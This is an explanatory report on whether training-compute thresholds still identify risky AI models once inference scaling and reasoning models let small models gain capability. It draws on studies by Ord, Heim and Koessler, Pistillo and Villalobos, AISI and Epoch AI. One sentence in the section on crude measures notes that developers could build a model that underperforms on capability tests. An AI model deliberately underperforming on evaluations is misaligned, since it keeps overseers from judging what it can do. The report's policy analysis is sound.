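The example assumes that both companies pay the same price for compute. If the largest firms get chips more cheaply, or get them when others cannot, they gain a new advantage in place of the old one. And if Ord is right about smaller firms, costly inference would reduce the number of people who can use a powerful model but increase the number of companies that can offer one, so regulators could no longer rely on there being only a few providers.

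### Can governments find the chips?

Heavy use does need a lot of hardware. In ChinaTalk's interview, Lennart Heim described a model that used to reply in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use those chips. A country or company short of chips might serve one million people instead of ten million.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) comes closest to making the further claim that governments can see this hardware and use it to control AI, though it does so cautiously. It suggests that high inference demands may require cloud access, a potential point of leverage for know-your-customer rules, under which cloud companies check who their clients are. It immediately adds that distillation is moving inference onto local and privately controlled hardware. Caputo had also proposed cloud reporting, but as a way to repair rules that were failing.

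Ord did not hold this view. He expected governments to learn less by watching the largest data centres, because companies can spread inference over many sites much more easily than they can spread training. In October he added that know-your-customer rules, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls would probably become less effective, because more companies can supply inference compute.

### Does capability stay expensive?

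The argument holds only if each level of capability stays expensive to use after release. Kidd himself wrote that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs 1,000 times too much today would reach an ordinary price in three years.

That may not matter for rivalry between states. If the best system always needs many chips, the country with the most chips keeps its advantage however cheap last year's system becomes. Protection against terrorists is different, because an attack needs a fixed level of help. Once a model can give that help, the protection lasts only until the model becomes cheap enough for a terrorist to use. Heim told ChinaTalk that any given capability becomes easier to access over time, which makes it hard to build a national security policy around specific capabilities. By September 2026, Ansari was describing capabilities that had once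 needed cloud-scale compute and now fit into small models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can check the customer.

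## The view that training compute remains a usable basis for rules

Some researchers continued to defend training-compute thresholds after o1. They argue that a FLOP count only has to identify, early and with little effort, which models need a proper examination. This is a weaker claim than the one critics attack, since it does not require the count to prove that a model is dangerous.

Heim and Leonie Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest version of this argument in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. They acknowledged that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it correlates only loosely with a model's loss (its error at predicting text), loss only loosely with what the model can do, and what it can do only loosely with risk.

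### Why start with a crude measure

They argue that regulators can find out how much compute a model uses in training, and can do so early. Anyone who knows which chips a developer used and for how long can calculate the FLOP. In their example, one Nvidia A100 chip, performing 312 trillion operations a second, completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take about 53,000 chips running at full speed for a week. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the developer's data or code. Developers also plan large runs in advance, so they know the approximate total before training starts and can tighten security before there are any weights to steal.

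A compute threshold is hard to evade, because with a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold also spares universities and start-ups until chips get cheaper.

Some other measures follow risk more closely but are harder to use. These are some of the pair's own first-pass ratings:

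| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of a model's capabilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |

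Developers can evade capability tests by choosing which tests to run or by building a model that underperforms on them. Testers also struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability.

Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, while a more precise measure should determine which more burdensome safeguards the developer needs. A developer whose model crosses the threshold but proves harmless can then drop the extra precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency takes a similar approach in its ecological risk assessments, first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studying the site in depth. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's criticism raised real problems but misdescribed how existing laws use thresholds.

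Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual, and they doubted that improvements made after pre-training would let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a precaution. OpenAI released o1 within weeks. Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold gain for reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks, meaning that an ordinary model of similar scale would need ten times the training compute to match them. The change came faster than Heim and Koessler expected, but on these benchmarks it was about the size their safety margin allowed for.

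### Compute used outside training

In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article republished by the Institute for Law and AI, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny, but they focus more on what happens after training.

More inference compute can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. An attacker with more chips can run more copies, or run them faster, to attack networks, manipulate markets or tailor disinformation to individuals. Inference can also raise capability, so a developer could use less compute for training and make up the difference with inference.

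Pistillo and colleagues considered using the compute used for a single answer as another sign of what a model can do, but thought it might be impractical. Developers rarely publish the figures, and researchers know less about how inference compute affects capability than about how training compute does. A low figure also might not indicate a weak model, because a developer can remove weights that contribute little, or store the weights less precisely, and so cut the compute per answer without making the answers worse.

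They expected the cost to deter companies from increasing inference for all users, but thought doing so could still be worthwhile for narrow uses and for customers willing to spend more. They also suggested that some rules might need a lower threshold for open-weight models, because other people can train them further and nobody can recall them.

According to the article, training compute can matter even where no threshold exists. For example, a court deciding a negligence case could treat a very large training run as one sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

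### Four gaps and their repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways a developer could gain capability while staying under a threshold and proposes a legal fix for each.

| Route | Compute saved | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further | None, but the law may not add the stages together | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
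| Reuse: training a new model with help from an old one | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the old one was over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion: enlarging a trained model and training the new parts | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to a half, or cautiously to a fifth |
| Extra inference | About 2 orders of magnitude of training, or 3–4 in mathematics and coding | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

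Pistillo and Villalobos based the 15% on the smallest improvement in loss they considered reliable. Measured loss varies by about 1% from run to run, so they chose a 2% fall. On a standard scaling law, this takes (1/0.98)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. They treat this as the point at which fine-tuning starts to create new abilities, but a slightly lower loss need not bring any new ability. The rule is still practical because fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so regulators could ignore the tens of thousands of modified models online and still count the heavy reinforcement learning behind a reasoning model.

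The fix for reuse might cover Ball's best example, o1-mini. If OpenAI distilled it from o1, and o1 was over the EU threshold, o1-mini would be covered however little compute its own training used. But a company can keep the stronger model in-house and release only the smaller one, so regulators would have to check for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

The proposed fix for inference is the weakest. Pistillo and Villalobos start with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP and increase its inference compute per request. They call the increase three orders of magnitude, but their own figures make it four, or 10,000-fold. They treat it as equivalent to 100 times more training compute, which brings the model to 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord used the same model and the same increase but arrived at 10²⁷. The estimates differ tenfold because Pistillo and Villalobos assume that gains on most tasks level off.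 A legislature would have to write a single exchange rate between inference and training compute into law.

They acknowledged that extra inference makes every use of a model more expensive, so few developers may bother to evade a threshold this way. They also warned that in mathematics and coding, where the savings are largest, regulators might have to watch hundreds of models trained on as little as 10²² or 10²³ FLOP.

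### Ord's revision

Ord moved towards the defenders of training-compute thresholds during 2025. His abstract first warned that inference scaling at deployment would "derail" governance by thresholds, but by October the wording was "potentially undermine". The heading of his passage on thresholds began with "Breaking" in February and "Complicate" in October. Both versions include a 10²⁴ model that performs like a 10²⁷ one, but in October Ord wrote that the problem does not necessarily mean abandoning thresholds.

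He also argued that models trained with a lot of compute can benefit from inference scaling too, and that the most capable models will probably still rely on a lot of compute. He repeated his February point that inference gains level off. He told regulators to account for heavy inference when they assess a model, because its instant answers may understate what it can do.

Ord's old rule of thumb illustrates both the first reason and its limit. By that rule, if two models trained on 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP both get 10,000 times the usual inference, they perform like models trained on about 10²⁶·⁸ and 10²⁸·⁸. The gap between them is still a hundredfold, so a regulator can still use training compute to find the strongest models. But the smaller model now outperforms the larger one at its usual inference. If lawmakers chose 10²⁶ because they thought models became dangerous at about that level, the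 smaller model is now dangerous by that standard but still exempt.

The defence therefore works for rules that compare models with each other, but not for rules based on what a model can do. Heim and Koessler had drawn the same distinction, writing that improvements after pre-training may raise what every model can do without changing the ranking much. The EU's test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the defence applies to it. But a model's usefulness to a terrorist depends on its capabilities, not on its rank.

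Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis supports the claim about ranking. He wrote it on a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had proposed a treaty built on compute thresholds. He grouped models by training compute and found that groups with more training compute scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. Newer models also score higher for the same number of tokens, so some of that advantage may come from better algorithms.

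A cleaner comparison uses two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times the training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla found that large models tended to have the advantage on harder tests, which matter most for dangerous abilities. But the comparison covers only one pair of models from one developer.

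### Counting the inference used in training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saw reasoning models as a continuation of earlier scaling. In a January 2025 essay that Ord quotes, he wrote that now and then "a new type of scaling is added to the training process". From 2020 to 2023 companies had mainly scaled pre-training, and in 2024 reinforcement learning on chains of thought became a new focus. Ord disagreed because he thought scaling inference differs from scaling pre-training in ways that matter for governance.

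Amodei's description covers half of what OpenAI showed with o1. The compute used to teach a model to reason is training compute, so a rule that counts all training compute will include it. His description doesn't cover the compute later used to answer a user's hard question, which is what worries the critics.

The same goes for inference-during-training, which on Ord's reading counts as training compute under the EU's Act. If one answer from a GPT-4-class model with 10,000 times the usual inference takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, a developer that generates a million such answers as training data uses 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the EU threshold before counting any other training compute.

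But this defence conflicts with Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and remeasuring every modified version of a model would have been a burden. For xAI's Grok 4, whose post-training took roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, counting only pre-training would miss about half the total. That makes little difference for a model far above the threshold, but counting only pre-training could exempt a developer that starts with a modest model and uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

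Even a full count of a company's compute has a gap if the company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, because the compute used to make that other model appears in the other company's total. The fix that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for reuse would close this gap, provided the regulator can find out where the training data came from.

Ruiloba Portilla considered inference-during-training harder to dismiss than inference-at-deployment. He estimated that the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year, so a developer can produce more reasoning data for the same money. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which do not reduce the FLOP used. But part comes from smaller, more efficient models, which let a developer produce the same data while using less of its allowance under a threshold.

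### The small model used heavily

The critics' best reply is that Heim and Koessler's second stage, testing, corrects only false positives. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, tests can clear it and the developer loses some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Missing a small model that is used heavily is a mistake of the second kind. Ord expected the threat to begin with someone using an enormous amount of inference on a few important tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the expense of inference would discourage developers, but it matters much less to someone with a few questions than to a company serving millions of customers. The model could also be one that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 that appears to have fallen below the EU threshold.

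Defenders of training-compute thresholds accept that these miss some dangers. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Heim and Koessler would use other rules for some low-compute models. That is easier for a specialised chemistry tool, whose purpose is obvious, than for a general model that becomes dangerous only when someone uses enough compute to answer a question.

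The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but the burden on regulators and small developers grows with each reduction. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10²⁴. Regulators could probably cope with twice as many companies, but moving to 10²⁴ lowers the threshold by only one order of magnitude, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that extra inference can replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute on most tasks. For hacking, where a computer can check thousands of attempts, the threshold would have to fall by three or four. More than 200 models already exceeded 10²³ FLOP when Pistillo and colleagues wrote, and a threshold that low would no longer exempt the small developers it was meant to protect.

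## Where the added computing power went, and what it bought

How far a threshold would have to fall depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace. In August 2024, a month before o1 came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind tested this trade on a language model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* examines whether a developer with a fixed budget should pre-train a bigger model or run a smaller one for longer on each question.

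### A small model against one 14 times its size

They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. They trained one copy of the model to revise its own wrong answers and another to score each step of a solution, so that a search could abandon bad partial solutions early. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Matching the method to the difficulty let them beat plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256.

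The rival model had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data, so its pre-training and every token it generated took 14 times the compute. Snell and colleagues let the small model spend the difference on inference. Suppose a small model has N parameters, reads P tokens in pre-training and generates G tokens over its lifetime, which takes 6NP + 2NG FLOP. Its inference can then grow by a factor k, where

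6NP + k × 2NG = 14 × (6NP + 2NG), so k = 14 + 39 × P/G

The factor depends on how heavily people will use the model. If it generates 0.16 tokens for every token it processed in pre-training, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute. At 0.79 tokens the factor is 63, and at 22 it is 16, because the saving on pre-training is spread over many more answers.

With light use, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, but with heavy use it kept its advantage only on the easier ones. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and a larger pre-training run was a better use of computing power.

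Ord was worried about light use, and the experiment supports him for questions the model can already sometimes answer, but not for questions beyond its ability. Snell and colleagues had chosen mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to reason from it.

Several of the conditions favoured the small model. It had special training in revising and checking, while the large one answered in a single pass. The researchers also used the correct answers to sort problems by difficulty, which is impossible when the answer isn't known, and did not count the compute this took. Revision also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers had to add a way of picking the best answer from the whole chain of revisions.

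Later experiments produced larger gaps. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But the best strategy varied with the problem's difficulty and with the separate model that scored the steps, and the tests again consisted of mathematics problems with definite answers.

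### o3's expensive puzzles

The best-known demonstration of heavy inference came in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute.

The extra compute therefore raised the score by 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord found that reasoning models often climb from 20% to 80% on a benchmark when inference rises a hundredfold, or 30 points per tenfold increase. By that standard, o3 was already on the flat upper part of the curve. Ord also noted that some combinations of model, technique and benchmark plateau below 80%. Even at the higher compute setting, the o3 preview failed about 9% of ARC Prize's public puzzles,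 including some that people find easy.

The cost per puzzle is less certain than the scores, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle at the higher setting, the figure Kidd used. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, and the estimate rose to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. At that price, the higher setting cost $4,560 per puzzle, for 57 million tokens, and the lower setting cost $26. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

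The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was also a different model from the preview, which OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium.

ARC Prize did not think compute alone explained the result. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and ARC Prize wrote that GPT-4 could not have reached o3's scores with more compute.

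### Measurements from 2026

The most systematic newer measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. They did not run every model on every benchmark.

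Each model could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. On the five non-hacking benchmarks, that was 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When a model's context filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. One version of the test gave feedback on whether each answer was right, while the other only acknowledged the submission.

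Scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench (jobs done through a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks needed 10 million tokens or more, and a few needed as many as 50 million. One hacking test simulates an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

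By contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Villalobos and Atkinson found the same pattern in 2023, with older models and much smaller budgets. Ord had predicted that developers would increase the amount of compute models could use before levelling off, and for checkable work they have.

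The hacking tests helped the model by telling it when it had succeeded. A real attacker gets much the same signal from a target, but someone designing a drug does not. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. It estimated the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A safety test with the smaller cap would have missed most of that ability.

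But longer tasks use more tokens, just as they cost more in wages when people do them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore defines inference scaling more narrowly, as spending more on AI relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If a model takes on a job ten times longer and uses ten times the tokens, its cost relative to a person has not changed. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this way, though it illustrated the point with invented data. It thought the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception.

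AISI's figures partly support this. Across tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times longer therefore took five to ten times the tokens, so tokens per hour of human work stayed level or fell. For the best models, though, the token cap rose twentyfold while task length rose only sevenfold. The cap per hour of human work nearly tripled, which is inference scaling even by Redwood Research's definition.

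Running a small model for longer does not necessarily let it catch a large one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on a shape-packing problem, with up to 50 million tokens each. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, led at every token budget. After 500,000 tokens it was already 525 Elo points ahead of the smallest, with 27 billion, a gap that in chess means winning about 19 games in 20. The larger model started high, improved no faster with extra tokens, and levelled off sooner. The study covered only one problem, with five trials per model, and different companies hosted the models, but its result agrees with the comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

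Extra tokens also stop helping when the first plan is wrong. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that post-trained another model, and tracked that model's score as the agents used more tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On the 2025 AIME, roughly 14 million additional tokens led to one more correct answer, which is within the noise. The agents kept refining their initial strategy and did not find a better one. Snell and colleagues had seen a similar limit on their hardest problems two years earlier.

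### Training or longer answers?

Generating those tokens takes compute after training ends. Developers were also putting more compute into reinforcement learning, and the two are hard to separate because reinforcement learning trained models to make use of long chains of thought.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement in one reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, came from training and how much from longer answers. He assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. For each benchmark, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far below that line the older model fell. He credited that gap to training and the rest of the gain to answers up to 30 times as long.

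| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data and split the credit about evenly between training and inference. They compared the older model with the reasoning model after switching its reasoning off. Even then, the reasoning model's answers were about twice as long, so Ord counted part of the gain they had credited to training as inference. His analysis covers one model from one company, and he pointed out that only the developers have the data to show what happens from one generation of reasoning models to the next.

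Ord then used OpenAI's two o1 charts to compare the returns from inference and reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A chart from o3's launch was consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute, would take around a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

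### Why reinforcement learning buys so little

Ord had offered an explanation in September 2025 in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, where he estimated how much a model can learn from each token it processes.

In pre-training, the model is shown the correct next token after every prediction. Each token provides at most 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. Ord checked the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, whose roughly 10¹² parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits. GPT-4 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

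In reinforcement learning on a problem with a checkable answer, the model writes a whole attempt and learns only whether it succeeded. That result provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. Over a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For a million-token task, it is about three million times less. Ord summarized the reduction in information per token as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

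Ord listed reasons to give this argument less weight. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than that in either kind of training. Developers can award partial credit, which carries more information than pass or fail. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of an online comment. And reinforcement learning had plainly worked. Ord guessed that it teaches a few skills deeply while pre-training teaches thousands at once, so progress on targeted benchmarks would come to indicate less about a model's other abilities. If he is right, developers should discover fewer abilities they had not aimed for.

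At first, developers could ignore the poor returns from reinforcement learning because they used so little compute for it. Ord supposed that o1's reinforcement learning had added about 1% to its pre-training compute. Using ten times as much for o3 would then have added about 10%, a small increase if it improves a model as much as tripling the length of every answer. That changed in July 2025 with Grok 4, when xAI showed a chart on which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. Once the two are equal, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that developers could make few further gains with such small increases in training compute, and that only inference compute was left to scale.

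Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference often improves results more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning, but disputes parts of Ord's argument. It notes that Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers, and that a better algorithm can change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total cost. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a rough estimate from one company's early charts, made before anyone had tried hard to improve the slope.

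### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had tried more pre-training first. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and many people took its reception as proof that scaling pre-training had failed. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, compared it with the eight text models in Meta's Llama 3 family, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as the trend across those models predicted. Its problem may have been commercial. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

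GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of earlier GPT models. Each generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that schedule GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI explained the drop with illustrative costs. A developer might spend $200 million on pre-training a model like GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

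OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it did not because post-training at that size needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and OpenAI was in a hurry, with competitors catching up or, in coding, already ahead. So OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as time allowed.

Epoch AI doubted that this could last. Post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months. Once it makes up much of the total, tripling it nearly triples the whole budget, so developers could not keep that pace for much more than a year. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

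These comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Media reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that experiments also used more of OpenAI's compute that year than serving customers did. So the largest use of OpenAI's chips in 2024 was the search for better methods, which fits neither of Ord's scenarios and is mostly left out of a count of one model's training FLOP.

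### Which of Ord's scenarios happened?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released that year. A mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is uncertain. If half of it went to reinforcement learning, that share would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Ord put Grok 4's post-training at about 10²⁶.

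OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no published figure shows whether Epoch AI's forecast was right. Some outsiders infer, largely from prices and release dates, that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came from new, larger pre-training runs.

Ord's deployment scenario assumed that the underlying models would stay at roughly GPT-5's level, or improve slowly, while extra inference supplied most of the new ability. But new models have outperformed older ones given the same token budget. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score in December. AISI also found that newer models solved some tasks with fewer tokens, although they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Training had improved, but outsiders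 cannot tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, data from reasoning models, bigger pre-training runs or better algorithms.

Inference-at-deployment best describes the first year of reasoning models, when the gains came mostly from longer answers and reinforcement learning was still a small cost. This judgement deserves moderate confidence, because the split of gains between training and longer answers comes from one Anthropic model and the cost figures are estimates about OpenAI. From Grok 4 onwards the record looks like a mixture, with users using far more tokens per task and developers using far more inference in training. Nobody has shown the strong form of inference-during-training, in which a language model improves the way AlphaGo Zero did. Any claim about which of the two uses contributed more in 2026 is close to a guess, because developers have not published how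 they divided their compute.

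## Proposals to add inference, capability or company-size triggers

Anyone trying to fix a training-compute threshold doesn't know how developers divide their compute. If inference-at-deployment matters most, the rule should cover a modest model that customers run for a long time, but if inference-during-training matters most, it should cover a strong model that never leaves the company.

- The small firm spends $80 million a year on AI research and development. It trained a reasoning model with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it rents chips from a cloud company to serve it. Customers can have the model reason for as long as they are willing to pay.
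- The large firm spends $3 billion a year. It trained a reasoning model with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and only its own staff use it, in its own data centres.

The small firm's FLOP count is the figure that *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, gives for DeepSeek-R1. It is about a third of the EU's threshold, so the Act does not presume that the firm's model poses a systemic risk. But at Ruiloba Portilla's rate, about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The firm's customers would then need about four times the usual number of tokens to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 110 times to match one trained with 10²⁶. The second figure is less reliable because, on most language tasks, extra inference seems to make up for only about one order of magnitude of training compute.

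The large firm's model exceeds the EU's threshold, but on Ord's disputed reading of the Act, the firm has no duties until it puts the model on the EU market.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

The October 2025 version of Ord's revised rule pairs the 10²⁶ threshold with a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models post-trained for long inference. Both thresholds count only pre-training compute. If the large firm split its compute evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning, as xAI reportedly did for Grok 4, its model's pre-training used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would miss the 10²⁶ threshold but qualify under the lower one. The small firm's model would also qualify if its pre-training used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

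Ord was lukewarm about his rule because it requires judging whether a model's post-training is of the relevant kind, but that test may soon exclude very few models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observed that basically every other frontier company had copied o1's approach. If nearly all new models qualify, Ord's rule works like a plain threshold of 10²⁴, which at the end of 2024 would have covered about twice as many organisations as the EU's threshold.

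A regulator could replace the judgement with a numerical threshold for post-training compute. MIRI's proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and a regulator could use the same figure to trigger much lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute in 2025. For the small firm, that is between 3.5 and 7 × 10²³ FLOP, well above that threshold. But the regulator would have to know which FLOP belong to post-training, and developers can draw that boundary in several places.

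### What counts as training

Ball and Ramakrishnan listed questions that anyone counting FLOPs has to answer. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, are smaller models built on that design also regulated? They thought each question had many possible answers and expected US states to choose different ones.

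In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) start from the principle that a developer should count everything it spends on a project, including on work that did not end up in the final model.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Creating training data, or training a "teacher" model for distillation | Yes |
| Abandoned versions and repeated computation | Yes |
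| Queries bought from another company's model | Yes, by reasonable estimate |
| A model or dataset that someone else released for free | No |
| A free release by the same developer in roughly the previous six months | Yes, at the regulator's option |
| Work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests | No |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated work and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues think this would encourage developers to move work into exempt categories. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported a direct cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that Casper and colleagues say served as V3's teacher.

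The accounting rules can determine whether the small firm crosses the EU's threshold. Suppose its experiments, synthetic data and abandoned runs took twice as much compute as the final run. Counting everything gives 3 × 3.5 × 10²⁴ = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. If 3 × 10²⁴ of that had gone into training another developer's free model that the firm built on, the exemption would bring its total down to 7.5 × 10²⁴.

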